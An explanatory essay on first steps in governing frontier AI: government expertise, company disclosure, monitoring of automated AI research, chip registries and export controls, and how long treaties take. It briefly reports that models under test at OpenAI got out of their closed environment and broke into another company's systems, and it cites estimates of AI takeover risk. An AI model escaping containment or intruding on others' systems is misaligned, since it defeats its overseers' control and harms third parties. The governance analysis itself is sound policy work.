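# State capacity, transparency and monitoring of frontier AI as first steps in governance

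## What the calls ask for and who has made them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the companies that develop them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Governments learn about these models largely from the companies. Since about 2021 researchers and think tanks, and lately the companies' employees, have urged governments to change this. They want officials who understand the technology, a right to see what the companies are building, and proper enforcement of the rules on who may buy AI chips. Most of the proposals address the United States, where the leading companies are. Supporters see this work as a first step because it can begin without an agreement between states, which may take years.

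### Models, chips and agencies

A frontier model is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer feeds it enormous quantities of data and corrects the weights slightly after each batch. People in the field measure this arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. They use "compute" to mean both this work and the chips that do it. Using more compute is one of the main ways to make a model more capable, according to the Center for AI Safety in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, though engineers can also get more out of the same chips with better algorithms.

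Simple arithmetic shows why so many chips are needed. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. In *A Playbook for AI Policy*, Whitaker (2024) wanted to keep that threshold. A chip running continuously at 10^15 operations a second would take 10^11 seconds, or a little over 3,000 years, to complete a run of that size, while ten thousand such chips would take just under four months.

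Few firms can make these chips. Nvidia designs many of them, and foundries such as TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea produce them with machines that only a handful of American and allied suppliers can build. These machines include deep-ultraviolet immersion equipment, which uses light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, regards this equipment as the most significant chokepoint in making AI chips.

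Four public bodies come up repeatedly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls, which forbid sending listed goods or technology to certain buyers or countries without a licence. CAISSI, also in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

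### State capacity, transparency and monitoring

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions, and it depends on staff, money, expertise, legal powers and access. Transparency means that AI companies disclose information, either to the public or in confidence to a government. Monitoring means that a government continually collects and checks information on AI development, whether or not companies volunteer it.

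State capacity, transparency and monitoring can each easily exist without the others. Suppose a company publishes a long report on the dangers of its new model, and no official has the skill or access to check it. The public has transparency, but the government is still not monitoring anything. Now suppose the government, alarmed by the report, hires fifty excellent engineers but gives them no right to enter a company or demand a document. It has gained expertise, which is one part of state capacity, but the engineers can only read the same report as everyone else.

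### From measurement to pacing

An early version of the idea focused on measurement. By 2021, researchers were arguing that traditional governance could not keep up with AI, and that governments should fund permanent infrastructure to measure AI systems' capabilities and effects, starting with pilot projects. They expected better information to help governments steer the technology towards useful ends, as well as give them early warning of dangerous capabilities.

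In 2023 the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for comments on national AI priorities. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues replied for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, in *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that regulators needed more visibility into frontier development. They wanted developers to report training runs above a certain size, and sellers of compute to check the identity of very large customers, much as banks must. They also asked for a larger budget for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and better tools to enforce the October 2022 US controls on advanced chips for China. Monitoring companies and enforcing chip controls became the two halves of the later agenda.

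Nick Whitaker proposed similar measures for different reasons. He wrote his playbook in July 2024 for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank committed to individual liberty and economic opportunity. He wanted government to leave most of AI alone, but he made state capacity one of his four principles and asked for federal evaluation of the largest models, mandatory reporting of AI incidents and a reformed BIS. He wanted to keep the United States ahead while protecting it from dangerous models, and none of his four principles concerns an agreement with China.

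He thought that protecting the companies' secrets from spies would hold back rivals more effectively than chip controls did, because a thief who stole two years' worth of better algorithms could improve a model by an order of magnitude at no extra cost. He also wanted BIS to have power over foreign companies that rent American chips through the cloud, but advised it not to use that power immediately, because a foreign training run may be easier to monitor on an American server. Denying access could therefore make monitoring harder. IFP, writing two years later, treats Chinese access through the cloud as a gap to close.

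Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, takes an international deal as his goal from the start. Nick Marsh wrote the piece in December 2025 as a guest of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. He distinguishes four ways in which its development might go:

- Plan A: the United States and China agree to slow down and can check on each other.
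- Plan B: the US government builds a lead of a year or more and then spends it on making AI safe.
- Plan C: companies race with little government involvement, and the leader worries about safety.
- Plan D: companies race and the leader does not worry.

Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the best plan and also the least likely. He makes few firm recommendations for early steps to raise its chances. He says Congress should set up a joint select committee on AGI, perhaps for two years, with its own expert staff and the power to summon company leaders. The government should start a chip registry, a record of who owns AI chips above a set performance and where they are. It should also prepare a package of devices that could limit a data centre to inference (running finished models), so that an agreement against training new models would not require unplugging the chips. He wants planning to begin as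 soon as possible for a narrow deal that would start with mutual transparency about AI progress and checks on large data centres.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) is a blueprint for federal policy from OpenAI, one of the companies that would be monitored. OpenAI wants Congress to base a national framework on the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and to make CAISSI permanent and fund it properly. Once it has the staff, CAISSI would evaluate the most capable models before release. Independent assessors would also regularly give it findings on each company's progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then develop better ones in turn. OpenAI also asks for stronger chip export controls with fewer loopholes.

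Under OpenAI's terms, CAISSI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. If CAISSI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks. OpenAI would therefore let the government see a good deal more but limit what it could do in response. A company's support for monitoring is weak evidence that it would accept orders based on the findings.

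The current vocabulary comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement of a few sentences by employees of frontier AI companies, dated July 2026. The signatories write that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They add that no company or country can easily slow down alone while its competitors continue. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance.

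The signatories want the ability to slow development, but do not ask anyone to slow down now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the request more accurately than Gold's (2026) CNN report, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, which presents it as a call to slow development. The timing helped the signatories get attention. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had got out of their closed environment and broken into another company's systems, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying publicly that the industry might have to pace itself.

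One copy of the statement has 1,171 names, and IFP later counted more than 1,300. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and senior people at Meta and Google DeepMind. The Decoder quotes comments from several signatories, and their views differ. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes that they will not sprawl. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he thinks it is better to have a plan than to panic in a crisis. The signatures are good evidence that people inside the companies take the problem seriously, but they lend little support to any particular remedy.

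IFP tried to supply the remedies in a report of August 2026. It examined the employees' claims and found empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but much less certainty about how much such automation would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. IFP also objected, fairly, that "pacing" could mean almost anything, and proposed a conditional version. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are likely to carry severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and chips from that research to safety work, society's defences or the wider use of existing AI.

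Nothing in the report would trigger this today. The 23 recommendations are preparations, in seven areas:

- transparency about automated AI research (two recommendations)
- state capacity (three)
- guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability (one)
- verification technology, which would let one party to an agreement check that another is keeping it (six)
- resilience against cyberattacks and biological threats (two)
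- a longer American lead over China (seven)
- international cooperation (two)

The American lead is the area with the most recommendations. These include tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, a chip registry, and measures on electricity supply and permits for data centres. One of IFP's five criteria is that a measure should be low-regret, meaning that it costs little or brings clear benefits even if the risk turns out to be small. IFP holds that all 23 of its measures meet this criterion, which is more plausible for a larger stock of respirators for the next pandemic than for export controls.

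Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) went further than the statement he had signed. According to the news agency ANI's article *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026), the essay proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

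The most recent plan is for legislators. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote it after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms (80,000 Hours, *Archive*, 13 November 2026). President Trump opposes binding rules on AI, and overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so Wiblin suggests ways around one. Congress could pass measures both parties already support, such as stronger export controls and action against chip smugglers. It could fund CAISSI through a bill the president would find hard to refuse, such as the annual defence bill. The Senate could hold up nominees for AI posts. Both chambers could also make company staff testify under oath about which models they are training, how much compute they are using, and whether they have withheld any embarrassing safety tests.

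Marsh's select committee would be an obvious place to raise such questions. House Democrats were considering a committee on AI before the election, according to unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times article *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. Wiblin does not think any of this is enough. He thinks the race has to slow down while models are around the human level, and that advocates should be drafting much stronger laws now so that they are ready for the next incident that shocks the public.

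### The calls compared

| Call | What it wants monitored | Chips | When diplomacy begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | Large training runs; very large purchases of compute | Larger BIS budget to enforce the 2022 controls | Domestic agenda |
| Whitaker, July 2024 | The largest models; AI incidents | Stronger BIS, with powers over cloud access | Not among the four principles |
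| Marsh, December 2025 | Company progress, through a committee of Congress; location and ownership of chips | Registry and inference-only package; undecided on export controls | Planning for a deal at once |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Models before release; progress towards recursive self-improvement | Stronger export controls | Alongside the domestic work, among democratic nations |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Builds on existing monitoring of model releases | Nothing | At once |
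| IFP, August 2026 | Automated AI research; incidents; foreign AI development | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines; registry | In parallel, through the US–China dialogue of September 2026 |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Companies, from inside | No separate step | Third of three steps |
| Wiblin, November 2026 | Models in training, their compute, unpublished safety tests | Stronger export controls; action against smuggling | If the US decides to seek a treaty |

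The last column shows that hardly any of those who call for domestic first steps ask diplomats to wait. Marsh wants planning for a deal to start immediately, the employees' only request is for an international effort, and IFP has an agenda ready for talks with China. On these views, the work that a government can finish by itself comes first, but international talks can start on the same day.

IFP and Marsh disagree about export controls, which the column on chips does not show. IFP recommends controls on both chips and chipmaking machines. Marsh deliberately leaves them out of his firm recommendations and lists them among five policies in which he has low confidence. He grants that controls on chips would deny China a good deal of compute, but says they also encourage smuggling, which makes chips harder to count, and push China to build its own chip industry. He is somewhat more favourable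 to controls on chipmaking machines, and more favourable still to allowing exports of chips with built-in means of verification. He adds that opinions within the AI Futures Project differ.

Marsh and IFP both want the registry, which would track where chips are, but they do not agree on keeping chips out of China. "Chip policy" as a first step can therefore refer to either measure.

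## Why start with these steps if diplomacy takes time

The argument for beginning at home has five premises:

1. Governments know too little about frontier AI to choose good rules.
2. Agreements between rival states take years.
3. One country can begin to monitor companies and enforce chip controls under its own law.
4. These steps are low-regret.
5. They make a later agreement easier to reach and to check.

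All five are plausible in some form. But diplomacy's slowness, which advocates give as a reason to start with other steps, is also a reason to start diplomacy early. And if AI advances fast enough, there may be no time to prepare.

### What governments do not know

In August 2026, an official looking into whether AI was speeding up its own development would have found conflicting evidence. IFP reported that Anthropic's benchmarks put its recent Mythos models on a steeper trend than their predecessors. Independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up.

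Better evidence came in November from METR, a Berkeley non-profit that measures what AI models can do. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to staff, data on training and compute, and the results of unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's index of benchmark scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

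The Indian Express notes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the company had finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and these affected the result. The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

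METR saw the rest because Anthropic gave it access. The public saw much less, since Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but it applies much less to a government office that can keep secrets.

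Companies' own risk reports are a poor substitute for access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated research risks in Anthropic's February report and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought gave little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

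But better information might not tell a government what to do. METR had eleven weeks of unusual access, and its upper estimate is still more than twice its lower one. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, with great uncertainty, and changed its mind several times about what might slow progress. An official deciding whether to cap automated research next year would learn from this that the question is urgent, but would learn little about where to set the cap.

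One might also doubt that ignorance is what holds governments back. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and the main obstacle he describes is a presidential veto. Marsh thinks political will is low because few officials have grasped that AGI could arrive within a few years, and that expert staff would help change this. The events of November lend him some support. About two weeks after METR published its findings about Anthropic, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) attributed the recent alarm to those findings in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, and noted that a growing number of members of Congress wanted to ban recursive self-improvement.

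The premise therefore holds better for some rules than for others. A government cannot sensibly set a threshold for automated research until it can measure such research. But it already knows enough to require companies to protect their models' weights from theft, which Wiblin thinks Congress could do now.

### How long treaties take

The dates in this table run from when governments began formal work on each treaty to when the treaty took legal effect. Choosing a different starting point would change them a little.

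| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 5 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 4½ years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | 17 years |
| INF Treaty (intermediate-range missiles) | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6½ years |
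| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | Under 2 years |

Four of the six took more than four years. Part of the delay came after signing, while countries ratified the treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty needed those of the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and forty other states. A treaty between two countries can avoid most of this delay. The INF Treaty took effect less than six months after Reagan and Gorbachev signed it.

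The two quick treaties built on earlier agreements. New START drew on definitions, data exchanges and inspection methods from START I, which Washington and Moscow had signed in 1991 after nine years of talks. The Montreal Protocol followed the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to share research and observations on the ozone layer but did not commit to cutting ozone-depleting chemicals until the Protocol two years later. This is about the best precedent for starting with information, though it helped a great deal that chemical companies were close to having substitutes.

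The Partial Test Ban Treaty shows that diplomacy can sometimes move quickly. American, British and Soviet negotiators had been stuck since 1958, largely over how many inspections would be needed to catch secret underground tests. They met again in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled a treaty ten days later. The Cuban missile crisis, nine months before, had given both sides a strong reason to want one, and they reached it so quickly by leaving out underground tests. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side believed it could detect without entering the other's territory.

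A crisis can evidently shorten the last stage of a negotiation to days. But the 1963 negotiators could move fast partly because scientists had spent years working out which tests they could detect from a distance. Nobody has done the equivalent work for AI. Moving fast in 1963 also meant leaving underground tests out of the treaty, and the nuclear powers continued them for decades.

The table also makes diplomacy look better than it is, because it includes only talks that succeeded. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The treaties above fit that finding fairly well, since underground tests replaced tests in the air and the INF Treaty let both sides keep their missiles on submarines and aircraft. If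 advanced AI has no substitute, an agreement may never come, and the first steps would have to be worth taking without one.

### What happens to AI in the meantime

METR's best-known measure is the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* months. If it doubles every four months, for example, it grows 2^3 = 8-fold in one year and 2^6 = 64-fold in two. A model that could do 12-hour tasks at the start could then do 96-hour tasks after one year, which is nearly two and a half working weeks, and 768-hour tasks after two, which is more than four months of work. At that rate, the length would have grown about 35-fold between the start of negotiations on New START, the fastest treaty in the table, and its entry into force.

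*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives figures that can be used to check the four-month doubling time. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, could do 40-minute tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could do 12-hour tasks. That is an 18-fold rise in 14 months, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end implies a doubling time of nearly five months, and the upper end about two. In August 2026, IFP used a doubling time of seven months, which would mean growth of about 3-fold in one year and 11-fold in two.

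The interval is wide because METR is running out of hard tasks. To measure a model's ability, it needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached the upper end of the range METR can measure, at around 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. Once a model reaches that limit, METR cannot confidently estimate how far above it the model is.

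Critics also question what the tasks measure. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that a computer can score all of them, that none involves working with or against anyone else, and that mistakes rarely have consequences. METR had acknowledged these limits. Witkin adds that METR timed its tasks on a small and biased sample of people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work, and finds that models manage far shorter tasks there. He also finds that the length of task that models completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

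A 64-fold rise on METR's measure therefore doesn't mean AI would become 64 times as useful or dangerous. The comparison with treaties still holds, because even at IFP's slower rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown nearly eightfold between New START's first round of negotiations and its entry into force. Negotiators would finish with a different technology from the one they started with.

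### What one country can do alone

Much monitoring requires no international agreement and perhaps no new law. Marsh thinks the US government could probably compile its chip registry at home under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry. Abroad, it could start with its intelligence agencies. He expects they could find a high proportion of the world's compute without anyone's cooperation, because data centres are large and give off a lot of heat. Congressional committees can summon company leaders without the president's approval.

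The usual worry about national rules, that they handicap whoever adopts them, applies much less to a duty to report than to a limit on training. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that national standards work less well when countries race each other, because each has a reason to relax its own. This is a serious objection to a limit on training, because a company could lose its lead. Reporting takes some staff time, but it doesn't reduce a company's advantage if officials keep its secrets.

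The premise that the United States can act without waiting for diplomacy is weaker for chips than for companies. American law directly governs American sellers, but smugglers and resellers work abroad, and allied countries make some of the machines that chipmakers need. IFP therefore wants controls on "US and allied" equipment. The chip half of the agenda already depends on diplomacy with allies.

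A government may also fail to act even when it has the power to act alone. Hashim and colleagues think the prospects for federal legislation within a few months are grim, though not hopeless. They are more hopeful about the states. On 18 November California published a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, which recommends giving the state the power to cap recursive self-improvement and order emergency shutdowns. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on it from January. If California adopts the recommendations, the first binding limits in the United States could arrive before the federal government is ready to consider them.

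### Whether the steps are low-regret

In decision theory, the regret of a choice is the gap between how it turned out and how the best available choice would have turned out. A low-regret measure keeps that gap small whether the danger proves real or imaginary. IFP proposes five criteria for policy now. A measure should:

- target only those AI development activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
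- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely;
- avoid systematically disadvantaging the more cautious companies and countries;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

The claim about regret rests on the third criterion, which a measure can meet either by being cheap or by being useful for something else even if it is expensive. New power supply for data centres is on the list for the second reason.

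Funding CAISI is worthwhile even if the danger is uncertain, because it costs relatively little. IFP wants it to have at least $84 million a year. If the danger turns out to be small, the government will have lost at most what it spent, and probably less, since people who can test models for cyberattack skills would be useful anyway. If the danger is real and the office does not exist, the loss could be far greater.

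Export controls may be wise, but they are not "low-regret", because even their supporters cannot be sure whether they help or harm. They cost American companies sales whatever happens, and Marsh is unsure whether they make an agreement with China more or less likely. If they make one less likely and it turns out to be badly needed, the regret would be enormous.

IFP also argues that if something goes badly wrong before anyone has prepared, voters will demand action, and governments may adopt whatever measure is available, such as a general ban on new data centres. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan of IFP, suggests that with the right preparation, the United States might manage the dangers of automated research while AI advances faster than it does today. People who dislike slowing down can therefore support the preparations.

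Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* makes the general case for building capacity before choosing substantive rules. It rejects leaving safety to the market, because companies under pressure to move quickly will spend too little on it. It also rejects strict precautionary rules, because a government that does not yet understand the risks cannot know what to restrict. It proposes instead that governments prepare to regulate by requiring reports from companies, protecting whistleblowers, testing models before release, sharing information with allies and writing definitions that officials can update quickly. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the burden on companies would be negligible.

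The argument depends on five assumptions, which Winter and Bullock state openly:

- AI that transforms society is a real possibility within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
- Nobody yet knows how it will arrive or how best to govern it.
- It will need some governance eventually.
- Capable institutions take a long time to build.

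Someone who thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome will not accept the second assumption. The last assumption, that institutions take a long time to build, is a reason to start today but also a reason to doubt that they will be ready in time.

Winter and Bullock also overreach when they say the stakes are so high that almost anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly will be worthwhile. That reasoning would justify strict rules as readily as capacity, provided the rules helped at all. The better, more modest argument for capacity is that it is inexpensive and useful under many different futures. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a similar view from international relations. They think it is too early to say which of three international regimes for AI is the most feasible, but that some policies would be useful under all three.

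A government that can see into every AI company could misuse that access to favour its friends or take control of the technology for itself. Marsh rates this danger as minor, because American institutions are fairly resistant to a coup and much of the risk of concentrated power comes from company leaders acting in secret. This judgment is reasonable for expert staff and reporting duties, but less reassuring for emergency powers.

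### Whether they bring an agreement closer

Marsh says that a small investment in verification would "widen the bargaining range", meaning the set of deals that both sides prefer to no deal. Suppose, for example, that a government values an agreement that both sides keep at 10, continuing to race at 0, and being cheated without noticing at −30. If *p* is the chance of undetected cheating, the agreement is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 30*p*, or 10 − 40*p*. The government should sign only if *p* is below one in four. Better monitoring lowers *p*, so the government can accept some deals it would otherwise have to refuse.

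A government that does not know what its companies are training cannot credibly promise that they will stop, so monitoring American companies allows the United States to make that promise. Monitoring does not by itself make cheating seem less likely to China, because Chinese officials would have to believe what the American inspectors told them. The next stage therefore needs evidence that both sides can check. Marsh suggests that the American chip registry could later become international, or that the two governments could compare it with a Chinese one.

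Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that great powers would accept such checks. They argue that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects mainly regional powers, and that the great powers have never submitted to anything as intrusive. The INF Treaty is a partial exception, since American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. A harder problem is that some AI capabilities depend on secrecy. An army can let a rival count its shells without making them less effective, but if it shows the rival its cyber weapons, the rival can defend against them.

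Chips are probably a better subject for a first agreement than the abilities of models, because counting a chip doesn't make it less useful. Revealing a data centre's location does, however, make it easier to attack. The negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty made a similar choice when they settled for banning the nuclear tests they could detect.

### If automated research is a year away

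Paul Christiano was head of safety at the US government centre now called CAISSI from 2024 to 2026, and he sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. In an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. He says these numbers are based on judgement rather than a quantitative model.

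If Christiano is right, these first steps may come too late. The new Congress sits from January 2027. If it funds CAISSI through the annual defence bill, which presidents usually sign in December, the money would arrive at the end of the year in which he sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence. CAISSI could start hiring only then.

Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes the same complaint about Amodei, who had argued for starting with transparency laws because they would supply the evidence for stricter ones. Amodei estimated that powerful AI was one or two years away, and Transformer thought his plan looked "dangerously naive" on that timeline, since by the time the evidence is in, there might be nobody left in a position to use it.

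Hashim and colleagues quote the journalist Kelsey Piper, who has watched people in the San Francisco Bay Area give up on legislation and treaties because they expect recursive self-improvement so soon. That leaves them trying to persuade AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Piper calls this "a terrible plan" and thinks these people underestimate how fast Congress can move.

She has a point, but saying that Congress might hurry is a weak reply to someone who expects disaster next summer. A better reply is that nobody knows the date. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, and also if it fails when the crucial events come later. Christiano's own estimate implies about a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes more than a year. In most of those cases, an office that opened in early 2028 would still have work to do.

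Christiano objects to preparing while development continues at full speed, not to monitoring itself. He worries that current methods of assessing risk are too immature for anyone to notice when things start to go wrong. He thinks the companies should probably slow down now, until their security and governance are good enough to let them slow down later when they need to. In *Import AI 468*, Clark (2026) compares the world to a car with an accelerator but no brake and few instruments, and welcomes IFP's proposals as a way to build the brake and the instruments. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is helping to speed up development himself. Most of the first steps improve monitoring, but the ability to slow down matters more if danger is already close.

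Short timelines should at least change which steps come first. Congress can issue a subpoena within weeks, and a company can admit an outside evaluator about as fast. A new office takes a year or more to staff, and devices for monitoring data centre activity have to be invented and tested. A government that takes Christiano seriously should begin with steps that would work by the spring, and also start the slow projects in case he is wrong.

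### What follows about the order

If agreements take years, a government that wants one by 2030 should already be in talks. Marsh adds that delay makes a deal harder to verify, because China keeps building its own chip supply chain and there is more compute to track down every year.

The five premises do not settle the disagreement between IFP and Marsh over keeping chips out of China, or whether to slow AI development in the meantime. Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy regulation until the need for it is clear, while Christiano thinks the need is already clear. Under either position, a government could build the same office, hire the same people and ask the companies the same questions.

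## Deciding what the government needs to know

AI companies can produce endless figures about their models, and most of them would not change anything a government does. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, describe measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty, and they advise governments to work out what they need to measure before looking for tools. For each figure, officials can ask which decision would come out differently if it were higher or lower. Four decisions matter most:

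| Decision | What officials must find out | What to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Warn ministers, agencies or the public | Whether dangerous abilities are arriving sooner than expected | Results and rate of improvement of unreleased models; incidents |
| Test a model | Which models to test, when, and for which dangers | Notice of large training runs and of internal use; the company's own test results |
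| Restrict an activity | Whether a company has crossed a threshold, and where its chips and staff would go instead | Compute by use; how much research runs without human review |
| Negotiate with another state | What companies on each side are doing, and what each side could check | Total compute and its uses; intelligence on foreign companies |

A government can base a warning on a rough figure if it gets the figure quickly, because a false alarm may lead to no more than a few unnecessary meetings. To order a halt to a training run, it needs a figure that would hold up if challenged in court. Negotiators need figures that the other government can check, so a count of chips is more useful to them than a benchmark score.

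In 2021 Whittlestone and Clark thought governments could learn most of what they needed from published research and products on sale. They expected officials to see no more of a company's systems than an ordinary customer would. Their model was the US standards institute NIST, which in 2019 tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. That approach does not reach models that companies use only internally, and much automated AI research is done with such models. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, finds that evidence about this research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. Even with better evidence, the report adds, an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

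IFP builds partly on CSET's work and sorts the information worth disclosing into five categories.

### General capabilities and the science of AI

To forecast AI progress, officials need to know how capable models are and what makes them better. The usual evidence of capability is a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks. IFP also wants results on long tasks and on messy, hard-to-specify ones, along with scaling laws, which relate the resources put into a model to its performance. An official who knew how much ten times more training improves a model could estimate the capability of next year's models from this year's chip orders. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that people outside the companies understand these relationships poorly.

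A company can make a model look more capable than it is by training it on tasks that resemble the benchmark, allowing it many attempts, or leaving out tests on which it did badly. It can also make progress look slower by publishing scores only for released models. Officials should therefore ask for every result, including those of unreleased models, along with the number of attempts and the tools the model had for each.

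IFP would make most of this public. It points out that OpenAI published GPT-3's design, training method and data in detail in 2020, and that Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022. Scores for unreleased models are more sensitive, but they show only how far ahead a company is, not the methods it used.

### Ability to do AI research

A model can be excellent at chemistry and still be little help in building its successor, so IFP wants separate tests of engineering, of devising and running experiments, and of managing research. Engineering is the easiest to score, because testers can measure whether a program runs faster. Judging whether a model has chosen the right experiment is much harder, since the answer may take months to emerge.

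IFP cites a case in which Anthropic's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar period of five to seven days. The result is striking, but it comes from a single problem and a comparison with only two people.

One reason for governments to run their own tests is that a company can choose tests that give the results it wants. It could test a model without the tools its own researchers give it if it wanted to avoid attention, or choose problems whose answers are easy to check if it wanted to impress investors. Governments can publish the scores from their tests but should keep the tasks secret, because a company that has seen the tasks can train on them.

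### How far each company has automated its research

Ability and use can come apart, since a company may not trust a capable model with important work. IFP's indicators of use include:

- the number of human research staff, and how much AI the company uses in research
- compute spent on experiments designed by AI, compared with experiments designed by people
- which tasks the company gives to AI, and how often a person reviews or intervenes in each kind
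- the gap in ability between internal and released models
- the rate of improvement, and how much of it comes from compute, data and better algorithms
- compute by use
- researchers' own impressions.

Most of these figures come from company logs, so outsiders cannot reproduce them, and the definitions are loose enough to mislead. A company might call a task automated even though a person had to step in twice, or count a glance at a summary as human review. Officials could also ask what share of the research budget is spent on compute rather than salaries. That would be harder to misrepresent, because the company's accountants need the same figures.

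IFP would also make most of this public. There is a good case for publishing rates of automation and human review, but a weaker one for publishing the exact causes of a company's progress, which a rival could copy.

### Risk management and incidents

Frontier AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangers they look for and what they will do about them. A government needs to know whether staff follow these frameworks, so it should collect records of the decisions staff made under them and of incidents in which safeguards failed.

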